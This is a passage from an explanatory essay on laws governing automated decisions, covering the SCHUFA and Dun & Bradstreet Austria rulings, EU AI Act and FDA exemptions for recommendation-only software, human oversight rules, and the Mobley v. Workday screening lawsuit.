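The guidelines also help little when one company calculates the credit score and a bank uses it. The scoring company can say that it decides nothing, and the bank can say that its employee makes the decision.

### The refused loan

*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the Court of Justice of the EU usually called the SCHUFA judgment, arose from a lender's refusal to give a loan to a woman identified as OQ. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had given the lender negative information about her. SCHUFA's scores estimate how likely a person is to do something, such as repay a loan. The software assigns the person to a group of people with similar characteristics, on the assumption that the person will behave as they did.

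OQ asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and told it to erase some entries she said were wrong. SCHUFA gave her the score and a broad outline of its methods but refused to disclose which factors it had used or how it had weighted them, citing trade secrecy. It added that it only sent information to its contractual partners, and that they made the actual decisions.

In October 2018 OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of the state of Hesse, who rejected her complaint in June 2020. She then went to the administrative court in Wiesbaden, which asked the Court of Justice whether calculating a score is in itself an automated decision if the recipient "draws strongly" on it.

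SCHUFA gave OQ the recommendation-only defence, saying that it had not made the decision itself. This was accurate but incomplete, because the lender that made the decision did not know how the score worked, and SCHUFA did.

### How the Court reached its answer

Article 22 applies only if there is a decision, the decision rests solely on automated processing, and it has legal or similarly significant effects.

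The GDPR does not define "decision". The Court pointed out that Article 22 covers acts that change a person's legal position and acts that otherwise affect her significantly, and that, according to the preamble, a decision "may include a measure". It therefore interpreted the word broadly, to include the result of calculating someone's creditworthiness.

The Court dealt with automation in one paragraph. Everyone agreed that SCHUFA engaged in profiling, the automated evaluation of personal characteristics. The bank's employees were irrelevant at this stage because the Court was asking how SCHUFA had produced the score, not how the bank had decided to refuse.

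The Wiesbaden court found that banks refuse a consumer's loan application "in almost all cases" when the score is insufficient. The Court of Justice accepted this finding and concluded from it that the score itself significantly affected the applicant.

The Court then considered what would happen if scoring counted only as preparation and the bank's refusal were the only decision. SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation of an automated decision, because it would not have taken one. The bank might owe her an explanation but generally would not have the information needed to give it. Companies could circumvent Article 22 by dividing the work between them, so the Court read the article broadly to prevent this.

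The Court held that an agency engages in "automated individual decision-making" when it automatically calculates a person's credit score and a third party relies heavily on that score to establish, implement or terminate a contract with that person.

Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains the result by saying that even if people were involved at the banks, they followed the scores in almost all credit decisions. This is nearly right, but the finding covered only low scores, and the Court used it to establish the score's effect. If a bank hired more reviewers, SCHUFA's software would still produce the score, and the score would fall outside Article 22 only if the bank stopped refusing nearly everyone with a low one.

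The judgment does not dispute the defence's second premise, that the person who receives an output can reject it. A bank was free to lend to someone with a low score, but the Court disregarded this freedom because banks hardly ever used it.

The Court's reasoning about a gap in protection shows that a narrow reading would have bad consequences, but not that a score is a decision in any ordinary sense. An article on Verfassungsblog (2023) found this less clear than the Court did, and noted that the score counted as a decision because of a factual finding about the banks. Lawmakers could have closed the gap more directly by requiring every credit agency to explain its scores, whatever its clients do with them. But the Court could only interpret the existing provision, and under a narrow reading OQ would have had no one to ask for an explanation.

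### What a scoring agency has to do

Unless an exception applies, a score that meets the test is unlawful even if the person affected has not objected. Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, stresses that the credit agency, and not just the lender, must comply.

The contract exception does not clearly fit an agency, since in a case like OQ's the contract she wanted was with the lender. But the GDPR refers to a contract between the person and "a data controller", meaning an organisation that determines how and why to use personal data, so an agency could argue that the lender's contract is enough. The Court did not settle this, because the Wiesbaden court had asked about authorisation by national law.

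The only provision of German law that might have permitted SCHUFA's scoring was section 31 of the Federal Data Protection Act. It allows the use of scores on certain conditions, for example that the data are demonstrably relevant under a recognised statistical method and are not only addresses. The Wiesbaden court doubted that this was enough, because the section regulates the use of a score and not its creation. The Court of Justice left the question to the German judges, but said that if section 31 was incompatible with EU law, SCHUFA would be violating the prohibition on automated decisions. The German government proposed a new section on scoring in February 2024, but parliament did not pass it before the early election a year later.

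A national law that authorises scoring must also contain safeguards. According to the Court of Justice of the EU, these include sound statistical procedures, measures to minimise errors and prevent discrimination, and the rights to human intervention and to challenge the result. The agency is the right party to carry out most of these duties because it can test its scores across all its records.

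It is harder to decide whether human intervention should happen at the agency or at the bank. An agency employee can correct a wrong entry and recalculate the score, but may know nothing about the illness or divorce behind a missed payment. A bank employee can listen to that explanation but cannot work out how it should affect the score, so an applicant with a good case may need to persuade both.

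The judgment did not establish that OQ's score was wrong or that she should have received the loan. It also did not clear the lender, whose refusal can itself be an automated decision if nobody there makes a real assessment.

### What an explanation must contain

The Court said more about explanations in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the EU, 2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a woman called CK a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her creditworthiness too low.

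Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain social and demographic data about her "equal weighting". According to the court in Vienna that later heard the case, the information she received even suggested she was creditworthy. An Austrian court ruled in October 2019 that the agency had not explained enough. The agency provided nothing further, but Vienna's city council, which was responsible for enforcing the ruling, decided that the agency had already met its duty to explain.

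CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to work out what the agency owed her. The expert's list was long:

- the personal data that the agency had used, such as her date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula
- the value that she had received for each factor
- the ranges within which different data receive the same value

To let her check that this information was accurate, the agency would also have had to produce a list of scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

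The Court of Justice held that people have a right to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the organisation actually applied to their data. The explanation has to be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies the duty. An organisation cannot refuse on the ground that its system is too complicated to explain. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell people how much the result would have changed if their personal data had been different.

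Most people would learn much more from being told what would have changed their credit score than from seeing the formula alone. Suppose an applicant has 560 points and needs 600. Three more years at her current address would have added 50 points, and being ten years older would have added 60. If she learns this, she can check whether the agency has her address history right and ask whether it should be using her age.

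An explanation of this kind can still mislead by omission. If an agency mentioned only the address, it would be truthful, since a longer stay would have been enough, but it would hide the effect of age. The Court limits this tactic by requiring that people can understand which of their data the agency used, though it is less clear that the agency must state the effect of every factor. If the lender sets the pass mark, the agency can say how many points a different address history would have added, but not whether the lender would have approved the loan.

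Glenn Rodriguez, the New York prisoner, needed this sort of explanation of his COMPAS score. But even a good explanation of one person's score doesn't show whether the system is accurate for similar people.

An organisation can no longer withhold an explanation just by claiming that it would reveal a trade secret. It must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access wherever a trade secret was at stake. In Wisconsin, by contrast, the judges upheld Loomis's sentence without seeing how COMPAS weighted its factors.

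### Two banks and one score

The "draws strongly" test makes the legal status of a score depend on how the lender uses it. Suppose an agency gives the same low score to 1,000 applicants at each of two banks. Bank A refuses 980 of its applicants. Bank B looks more closely at income and savings and refuses 550.

Bank A's behaviour, unlike Bank B's, matches the finding in SCHUFA that low scores lead to refusal in almost all cases. If a man applied to both banks on the same day, with the same score from the same software, the agency would therefore have made an automated decision about him for Bank A but probably not for Bank B. Someone who applies only to Bank B and is among the 550 would probably have no right to the explanation that the Court described in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, even if the score was the reason for the refusal. She could still ask for a copy of her personal data, since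 that right does not depend on Article 22.

The judgment sets no threshold for the refusal rate. A rate of 98% is presumably high enough, but a national court would have to decide whether 80% is. The word "insufficient" is also unclear. If it means "below the bank's own pass mark", then a bank that applies its pass mark consistently will, by definition, refuse almost everyone with an insufficient score. Setting the mark is also an important choice by the bank, which makes it harder to describe the agency's score as the whole decision.

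A refusal rate is also an imperfect measure of influence. Some people with low scores would not get a loan even if the bank had never seen the score, because their income is too low. To know how much the score matters, we would need to compare the refusals with those that the bank would have made without it. With invented figures for the two banks, the comparison might look like this:

| Of 1,000 applicants with low scores | Bank A | Bank B |
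|---|---|---|
| Refused | 980 | 550 |
| Would have been refused without the score | 900 | 50 |
| Refused because of the score | 80 | 500 |

Here the score causes far more refusals at Bank B than at Bank A, but only Bank A's refusals fit the Court's description. A court could avoid this result by interpreting "draws strongly" as a test of whether the score caused the bank's decision, which would fit the Court's remark that the score plays a "determining role". But it would then need evidence of what the bank would have done without the score, which is much harder to obtain than a refusal rate.

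The agency may not even know the refusal rate, because it sends out a score and need not learn whether the bank made the loan, let alone why. If Bank B becomes stricter next year, the agency's scores could become automated decisions without any change to its software. An agency could ask its clients to report their refusals, or forbid them by contract to rely heavily on the score. The contract would not protect the agency if clients did so anyway, since the test concerns what they do. The agency would be safest treating all its scores as covered, which would also remove the difference between the two banks' customers.

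Applicants are in an even weaker position, because each sees only one refusal. OQ benefited from a court's finding about banks in general. Data protection authorities can demand information from the companies they supervise, so they can find out more easily than an applicant how a lender treats low scores.

One argument for the test is that a pattern across many cases is better evidence than a bank's assurance that its staff think for themselves. The test also reflects a real difference between the banks. Bank B lends to 450 people with low scores and can later see how many of them repay, whereas Bank A has only 20 such borrowers. If the score is wrong about a large group, Bank B is much more likely to find out.

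### Proposals to change Article 22

The European Commission has proposed changes to Article 22 in its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, objects that the proposal moves the article away from a prohibition with limited exceptions. The SCHUFA judgment relied on that prohibition, which made scoring outside the exceptions unlawful even if nobody complained.

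Member states were divided over the change. An early draft of their compromise text left it out, which EDRi welcomed in *The Digital Omnibus*. A second draft brought back a milder amendment. According to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), an explanatory note from April, the amendment keeps the prohibition and the three exceptions but clarifies in the preamble that an automated decision could be "necessary" for a contract even if a person could have taken it instead.

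At present, a customer can argue that a bank with competent loan officers does not need to automate its refusals. The proposed clarification would defeat that argument, although the bank would still have to offer human intervention to anyone who asked. If courts also let agencies rely on the lender's contract, SCHUFA and its competitors would depend much less on national laws such as section 31.

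The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that talks with the European Parliament will begin once it has agreed its own position. The privacy group noyb's *Ranking* (2026) counts more than 1,000 amendments on data protection and online privacy, so the wording may still change.

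Another part of the package leaves Article 22 unchanged but could make explanations harder to obtain. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, an article on the German news site netzpolitik.org, describes a study by Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec for the European Trade Union Institute. They took four workplace cases that had ended in successful claims or enforcement and considered how each would have turned out under the proposed rules. In one, six Uber drivers had asked how the company's systems affected their work, and in 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose personal data and meaningful information about certain automated systems. Under the proposal, a company might refuse such a request by arguing that the worker really wanted evidence for an employment dispute. This is a prediction about a draft, but the risk is plausible because people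 usually ask for an explanation when they are already considering a challenge.

### The British test of meaningful human involvement

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR when it left the EU and has since replaced its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision results from profiling.

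The act also lets organisations take significant automated decisions in most circumstances, as long as they inform the person and let her comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health information. For most credit decisions, the test therefore determines who gets these safeguards, not whether the lender may automate.

The British wording rules out the crudest use of the recommendation-only defence, in which an employee approves whatever appears on the screen. But it focuses on the person who decides, whereas the SCHUFA test concerns the effect of the score. Suppose Bank A's employees study each file carefully and still refuse 98% of low scorers. A British court could find their involvement meaningful, in which case the applicants would not get the safeguards for automated decisions. Under the SCHUFA test, the agency's score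 could still count as a decision.

A regulator can't judge whether human involvement is meaningful just by counting how often employees agree with the software. Suppose a system gives 10,000 yes-or-no recommendations and 200 of them are wrong. A perfect reviewer overrides exactly those 200 and leaves no errors. A careless reviewer who overrides 200 at random will on average correct 4 wrong recommendations and reverse 196 right ones, which leaves 392 errors. Both reviewers agree with the software 98% of the time. To tell them apart, a regulator would have to look at what they read, how long they spent on it and whether their overrides turned out to be right. In lending, it is especially hard to check whether an override was right when the loan was refused, because there is no repayment record.

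## Laws that exempt software which supports a decision

Europe's rules on automated decisions apply to individual cases, while two other laws classify software before anyone uses it. Under both, software that only makes recommendations can be exempt if it meets certain conditions. The EU's AI Act exempts some systems from its strictest duties if they do not materially influence decisions. A US statute exempts some medical software from regulation as a device, mainly because a health professional can check the basis for its recommendations.

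### The exemption in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act imposes its strictest duties, such as risk management, testing and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. Annex III of the act lists uses that count as high-risk, including assessing people's creditworthiness, screening job applicants, identifying people remotely by their faces, and helping officials examine asylum claims.

Article 6(3) makes an exception. The European Commission's *Article 6*, an official online copy of the provision, exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". A system can qualify on any of four grounds:

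- It performs a narrow procedural task. The law firm Freshfields gives the example of turning unstructured data into structured data.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already completed, for example by polishing the language of a letter.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, and is not meant to replace or influence the earlier human assessment without proper review.
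- It performs a preparatory task for an assessment, such as indexing or translating documents.

A system that profiles people never qualifies for the exemption, so one that scores people's credit or their risk of reoffending is always high-risk, however carefully a person reviews the scores.

It is unclear whether a system that meets one of the four grounds must also have no material influence on the decision. Software that translates an asylum seeker's statement performs a preparatory task, but one mistranslated date can make her look like a liar. The translation tool is exempt if one ground is enough, but it may not be if the absence of material influence is a separate condition. The article provides that the exemption "shall apply" where a system meets any of the grounds, which favours the lenient reading.

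The Commission had to publish guidelines on the article by 2 February 2026, but it released only a draft, *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), on 19 May. A final version is expected by the end of the year, according to *Draft High-Risk Guidelines* (2026) in the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The draft is not binding, but it rejects the simplest form of the defence that a system only makes recommendations. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, human intervention does not by itself take a system off the list. Freshfields adds that part of a larger system can avoid high-risk classification only if it is genuinely separable, does purely procedural or preparatory work, and does not contribute to the high-risk purpose.

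Providers, the companies that put a system on the market, decide for themselves whether the exemption applies. They must document their reasons before selling the system and show them to the authorities on request. They must also register it in a public database, as Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026* (2026) points out. This gives regulators and journalists a written claim to test later, though nobody has to approve it first. All four grounds depend on the system's formal role, meaning what the provider *intends* it to do. Northpointe intended COMPAS to help staff plan treatment, but a prosecutor used it to argue for prison.

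The Commission must delete a ground for exemption if there is concrete and reliable evidence that this is necessary to protect people. Such evidence may be hard to find, because providers of exempt systems, unlike providers of high-risk systems, don't have to monitor them in use. There is also no practical experience yet, because the rules for the uses in Annex III start on 2 December 2027 and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028, according to Tech Jacks Solutions (2026).

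### The US exemption for clinical decision support

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. In 2016 Congress removed some decision support from the legal definition of a device through the 21st Century Cures Act. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) explains the four criteria, all of which the software has to meet:

1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests on samples such as blood, or patterns or signals from equipment such as a heart monitor.
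2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as test results or treatment guidelines.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that she does not rely primarily on the recommendation when she decides about a patient.

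Under the recommendation-only defence, it is enough that a person can reject the software's output, but the independent-review criterion also requires that she can find out whether she should. The FDA advises manufacturers to identify the data the software uses and to explain in plain language how they developed and tested it, and on which patients. The software should also show the doctor what is unknown about her patient, including missing or corrupted data. This applies to proprietary software too, so a manufacturer that gave doctors a number from a secret formula, as Northpointe gave judges, could not expect an exemption.

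One of the FDA's examples shows how demanding this can be. A hypothetical tool, trained on 100,000 cases from 10 clinics, suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. The doctor has enough time and training to assess the underlying studies. The FDA would still regulate the tool as a device, because she cannot see which parts of the patient's record it used or which factors mattered most, and she does not know enough about the training data to judge whether the results apply to her patients.

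Software for urgent decisions also fails the independent-review criterion, because the doctor is unlikely to have time to review its advice. Software can escape device regulation if it predicts a patient's risk of a future heart attack, but not if it predicts a heart attack within 24 hours. The FDA justifies this by the danger of automation bias, citing only a 2004 conference paper. The concern is still reasonable, since the trial in Pakistan found that a chatbot's errors misled doctors even when there was no emergency.

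The FDA relaxed its policy on 6 January 2026 and issued a corrected version on 29 January. Previously, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, exempt software could offer only a list of treatments. Now the FDA will not enforce its device rules against software that makes a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. The change sensibly spares developers from padding a list with bad options, but software that wrongly rules out the right treatment may also present a single option, leaving the doctor with no alternative on the screen to make her hesitate.

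Lawyers disagree about how much the FDA's revised guidance changed. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) calls the changes incremental, while McDermott Will & Schulte's *FDA loosens the reins* (2026) describes a more hands-off approach that lets more products reach the market without prior review. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the FDA has not addressed tools that rely on proprietary algorithms or emerging evidence instead of well-understood and accepted sources.

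### One tool under both laws

Suppose that a company sells a tool for patients with chronic back pain. It reads a patient's medical record and recommends either physiotherapy or a referral to a surgeon, and a doctor decides. In Europe, a public health service uses the tool to assess who is eligible for the surgical clinic, which brings it under Annex III. The company considers four versions:

| Version | EU AI Act | US law |
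|---|---|---|
| Turns referral letters into a table of symptoms and dates | Probably exempt as a narrow procedural task | Probably exempt as a summary of patient data |
| Recommends a treatment and shows the guideline, the matching symptoms and any missing data | High-risk, because it profiles patients | Free of device rules in practice |
| Makes the same recommendation without showing its basis | High-risk | Regulated as a device |
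| Recommends a treatment for acute injuries and shows its basis | High-risk | Regulated as a device, because the decision is urgent |

EU law on medical devices might also apply to the tool. If that law required an outside body to assess the tool, it would be high-risk on that separate ground, and the company could not use the exemption in Article 6(3).

Better explanations can exempt the tool from regulation in the United States but not in Europe. The American exemption gives the company a good reason to explain how the tool reaches its recommendations. However, the tool can still be exempt if doctors only glance at the explanation and follow 98% of the recommendations, including nearly all the wrong ones. The FDA suggests that some developers should test whether users understand the software, but the company does not have to measure how many errors doctors catch.

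The European exemption has the opposite gap, because it does not require the company to make omissions from a summary easy to spot. If software that summarises referral letters drops a symptom, the doctor will not notice unless she reads the letter.

### The case for exemption

Many exempt tools are useful and fairly harmless. The FDA's examples include vaccination reminders, warnings about drug interactions, and alerts about duplicate tests. A false drug warning usually wastes a few seconds of a doctor's time, but a patient can die if a needed warning never appears. If the cost of regulatory review kept such a tool off the market, patients would be worse off, though nobody could identify the people it would have saved. The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex I* (2026) makes a related point about AI in regulated products, where the Commission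 wants to avoid "unnecessary regulatory burdens" for low-risk products. Exemptions also let regulators spend their limited time on dangerous systems.

The professional who uses the tool may already have duties that protect the patient. Under the FDA's guidance, she must hold a licence, registration or certificate to provide health care, and software that advises patients directly is not exempt. A careless doctor can lose her licence or be sued. These duties are a better argument for the American exemption than for the European one, which does not require users of exempt systems to belong to a regulated profession.

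But professional duties only help with mistakes that a conscientious professional could notice. Both laws assume that a person doing her job properly can compensate for errors in the software's output.

### When users cannot tell that a system is wrong

Buijsman and Veluwenkamp challenge that assumption in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (2022). They call a user epistemically dependent on a system if she cannot easily verify its outputs independently. Such a user may have full authority to reject an output, but she lacks the information to know when she should. This does no harm when the system is right, as it is most of the time. When it is wrong, she reasons from a falsehood and will probably make a bad decision, even if she is not to blame.

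Transparency does not necessarily let users judge whether an algorithm's answer is right. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp imagine an algorithm that chooses between two answers by flipping a coin. A user could understand it completely and still not know whether today's answer was right. The American exemption faces the same difficulty, because a doctor who understands how software reached its recommendation may still have nothing to check the recommendation against.

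One proposed remedy is to design systems that give users defeaters, meaning information that weakens the justification for believing an output. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the output is false. An undercutting defeater is evidence that the output is unreliable in this case, but not that it is false.

They apply this to the Dutch tax agency, which in 2013 introduced an algorithm to flag benefit applications for possible fraud. An official decided whether to investigate, but managers had deliberately given officials as little information as possible, so the screen showed only whether an application was suspicious. Officials could see the details only after deciding to investigate. Reviewing them took a lot of time, and officials often viewed flagged applicants so critically that small errors led to penalties. The system wrongly flagged many people with dual nationality. In 2020 the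 Dutch data protection authority found the use of dual nationality unlawful and discriminatory, and the affair contributed to the government's resignation in 2021.

An illustrative calculation shows what defeaters could have done. Suppose that 5% of applications are fraudulent, and that the system flags 80% of these and 10% of the honest ones. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp borrow a measure of evidence from the philosopher Matthew Kotzen, which in this case is

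log [ P(flag if fraudulent) / P(flag if honest) ]

The ratio inside the brackets is 8, so a flag raises the probability of fraud from 5% to about 30%. Now suppose that the official sees one further piece of information:

| What the official learns | Type of defeater | Probability of fraud |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing beyond the flag | None | 30% |
| The system flags 40% of honest applicants with dual nationality, and this applicant is one of them | Undercutting | 10% |
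| The applicant has paid tax at the stated address for years, which is true of 60% of honest applicants and 10% of fraudsters | Rebutting | 7% |

The warning about dual nationality reduces the ratio from 8 to 2. If the ratio fell to 1, the flag would provide no evidence and the probability would return to 5%. An undercutting defeater can't lower the probability any further, but a strong enough rebutting defeater could. The calculation for the tax records assumes that the algorithm has not already used them, since the official would otherwise count the same evidence twice.

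Designers can look for defeaters by listing the ways a system can fail. If the people it assesses have changed since its training, it can display a warning that a case is unusual. The tax agency's staff knew that some fraudsters had switched methods, but nobody updated the model or added an on-screen warning for officials. If the system lacks a relevant fact, applicants can supply it, for example with a letter from their childcare provider. Designers can also test for bias by changing only the applicant's nationality and seeing whether the flag disappears. If it does, Buijsman and Veluwenkamp classify the result as a rebutting defeater, but it seems closer to an undercutting one because it discredits the flag without showing that the applicant is honest.

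Defeaters have drawbacks, as Buijsman and Veluwenkamp acknowledge. They take time to read, and officials who must weigh conflicting signals may make worse decisions in some cases. An official who sees that an address checks out might approve every such application, including the fraudulent ones. Users may also come to treat the absence of a warning as a sign that nothing is wrong, which could make a wrong output without a warning even harder to catch than before.

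The evidence must also reach the user in time. In 1988 the crew of the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner after mistaking it for a military aircraft, killing 290 people. The ship carried a schedule of commercial flights, and a screen showed that the plane was climbing, not descending to attack. But time zones confused the operator checking the schedule, who missed the flight, and the screen showing the climb was far from the one the crew was using to track the plane's path.

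A different objection is that depending on a system can be reasonable, as it is with a good thermometer. The philosopher Durán defends computational reliabilism, the view that evidence of an algorithm's reliability can justify trusting it, even without an account of how it works internally. This is a good reason not to demand a separate check of every output, but it is weaker for people in a group for which the system is unreliable.

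### Human oversight under Article 14

For high-risk systems, Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to make effective human oversight possible. Overseers must be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, notice malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias and interpret the output correctly. They must also be able to disregard or reverse an output and to stop the system. The provider can build oversight measures into the software or specify what the deployer has to do. Another article requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

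This is more than a right to say no, and providing defeaters would be one way to comply. But the article regulates only the conditions for oversight and sets no minimum rate at which overseers must correct errors.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as finding a person in security footage by his face. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

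A second reviewer is most useful if she does not make the same mistakes as the first. If each misses 40% of false matches, both will miss only 16% when their mistakes are independent, but 40% when they are fooled by the same look-alikes. In Detroit, a colleague and a manager confirmed an investigator's choice of Porcha Woodruff, which suggests that the worse case is realistic.

Article 14 does not apply to systems that are exempt under Article 6(3). The EU exempts preparatory tools partly because a person makes the real assessment, but it does not require their providers to help that person make it well. The US exemption is more coherent on this point, since it applies only if the user can review the basis for the software's recommendations.

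### Green's criticism of oversight rules

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) argues that rules like these can do more harm than good. Green surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws.

The first is that people generally cannot do what the policies expect of them. They struggle to judge the quality of an algorithm's advice and to decide when to override it. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes a practical reason that Green gave in the Financial Times that year. He said that people who oversee automated decisions to ban email accounts have many cases to review and a tight schedule.

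The second flaw, which Green calls legitimation, follows from the first. Human oversight rules are meant to control flawed algorithms, but the promise of oversight also reassures lawmakers and the public, so agencies can adopt algorithms that would otherwise be too controversial or too error-prone. When something goes wrong, agencies and vendors can blame the human overseer.

In the earlier example of 10,000 cases, the software alone made 800 errors, and weak reviewers raised the total to 944. Suppose that officials working without software would have made 850. A parliament that rejected full automation but accepted the software with human review would then have 94 more errors than under the old procedure, and 144 more than under full automation.

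Green proposes to shift the main responsibility from individual overseers to institutions. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one for that decision at all and provide empirical evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public would then review the justification democratically, and the agency could not go ahead without approval. In the example, the agency would have to test its reviewers first and would find that they make the software's results worse.

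Green's evidence that oversight often fails does not show that it has to. West Fargo's police rejected the match that Fargo's police acted on, and in Dane County the judge's decisions were better than the risk tool's would have been. Better information and more time might help reviewers who now do badly. Green's proposal would let an agency keep human review if it had evidence that the review worked. The disagreement is therefore mainly about the burden of proof. Article 14 requires a provider to make oversight possible, whereas Green would keep the system out of use until someone had shown that oversight was effective.

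Human review can also be worth having even when it does not reduce errors, because an applicant may want someone to listen to her, explain the decision and take responsibility for it. This is a reason to give her a hearing, but it does not justify telling the public that the hearing makes the algorithm safe.

A more serious problem with Green's proposal is that institutions can also legitimise bad systems. An agency can commission a flattering study, and voters can approve inaccurate software. Democratic approval is an especially weak safeguard for asylum seekers, who cannot vote in the country deciding their claims. Evidence is also hard to obtain before a system is in use, because a trial with volunteers may not reproduce the caseload and pressure of the real job. An agency could start with a small, closely monitored pilot, but this would expose some people to a system whose safeguards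 nobody had yet shown to work.

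## Applicant screening and the liability of the software vendor

Human oversight can correct a wrong output only if somebody reviews the case. An employer with hundreds of applications for one job may let software determine which ones a recruiter reads, so nobody reviews the rest. Two American lawsuits seek to hold the makers of such software liable. The more advanced, *Mobley v. Workday*, has produced a series of rulings against the vendor, but no court has yet decided whether its tools discriminate.

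### How a low ranking can end an application

Screening software compares a job posting with an application. Workday's Candidate Skills Match, for example, uses AI to extract the skills mentioned in each and rates how well they match. According to the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), employers see the result as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low", unless it is pending or the software cannot produce a score. Workday also sells Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits an opening, and Fetch, which suggests people from an employer's past applicants.

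A recruiter who starts with the best matches and stops when she has enough good candidates may never open the applications labeled "low", even though the label does not reject anyone by itself.

Suppose that 400 people apply for a job, that 80 of them are suitable, and that the recruiter has time to read 40 applications. If she picked 40 at random, she could expect to find 8 suitable people. The software ranks all 400, and 24 of its top 40 are suitable. This benefits the recruiter, because she sees three times as many suitable candidates. She can also correct some of the software's mistakes by turning down the 16 unsuitable people in the top 40.

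She decides only among those 40 people, however, and 56 of the 360 applications she does not read are from suitable people. Even a perfect ranking would have left out 40 suitable people, since she has time for only 40 applications. The other 16 lost their places to less suitable people, and she cannot correct any of these mistakes, however careful she is.

Applicant screening is a problem for the first premise of the recommendation-only defence, that an output has no effect until a person acts on it. An applicant doesn't get the job if the recruiter ignores the application, whereas nothing happens to the person in a photo if an investigator ignores a facial recognition match.

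A ranking can also hide discrimination from anyone who examines only the recruiter's decisions. Suppose 100 of the 400 applicants are 40 or older and are as likely to be suitable as the others, but the software tends to score them lower. The recruiter is unbiased and interviews a quarter of the people she reads about in each age group.

| | 40 or older | Under 40 |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 100 | 300 |
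| Ranked in the top 40 | 4 | 36 |
| Interviewed | 1 | 9 |
| Interviewed, as a share of those she read about | 25% | 25% |
| Interviewed, as a share of all applicants | 1% | 3% |

The recruiter treated both groups equally, yet younger applicants were three times as likely to get an interview. Even a moderate bias in the software can cause this. If the scores follow a bell curve and about two-thirds of each group score within 10 points of their group's average, a gap of about 6 points between the averages is enough.

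### Derek Mobley's rejections

Derek Mobley is a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression. He has a finance degree from Morehouse College, a historically Black college. He says that since 2017 he has applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday's platform and that every employer rejected him. One job, at Hewlett Packard, asked for the same qualifications as the contract work he was already doing there. He sent another application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. Some employers required a personality test, on which he says people with depression and anxiety tend to do worse.

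In February 2023 Mobley sued Workday but not the employers. Workday answered that it only supplies software and that its customers decide whom to hire. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint in January 2024 but allowed him to amend it. According to Law and the Workplace's *Judge Grants Workday Inc.'s Motion to Dismiss in Groundbreaking AI Class Action* (2024), one gap in the complaint was that Mobley had not said whether the tools applied the employers' criteria, Workday's own algorithms or both.

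The amended complaint did better. In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, July 2024), Lin ruled that Workday could be liable as an agent of its customers. American anti-discrimination statutes count "any agent" of an employer as an employer. Lin held that a company can be such an agent if an employer has delegated to it a function that employers traditionally perform. Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers did this by letting its software reject or advance applicants.

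She gave a practical reason for this reading. At the hearing she had asked Workday to imagine a vendor that secretly designs its tool to screen out everyone who attended a historically Black college. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that a claim against the employer for intentional discrimination would require the employer to know about the design. If the vendor were not liable either, apparently nobody would be liable.

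Cooley's *California Federal Court Clears Path for Software Developers’ Potential Employment Discrimination Liability* describes the ruling as the first on whether developers of such tools can be independently liable. Lin dismissed Mobley's argument that Workday was an employment agency, because agencies find workers for employers and he had found the jobs himself. She also dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination, though he may ask to restore them if evidence of intent emerges. His claims of disparate impact survived, which concern practices that disproportionately harm a protected group, whether or not anyone intended the harm.

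At this stage a judge assumes that the facts in a complaint are true and asks only whether they make the claim plausible. Lin thought that more than 100 rejections, with Workday as the "common denominator", supported an inference of discrimination. That is a reasonable ground for letting the case continue, but it would be weak proof. If every application had an independent 5% chance of success, nearly 6,000 of every million people who sent 100 applications would be rejected every time without any discrimination, and those are the people most likely to sue. Workday told the court that 1.1 billion applications had ended in rejection on its platform since September 2020, so long runs of rejection by chance must be common.

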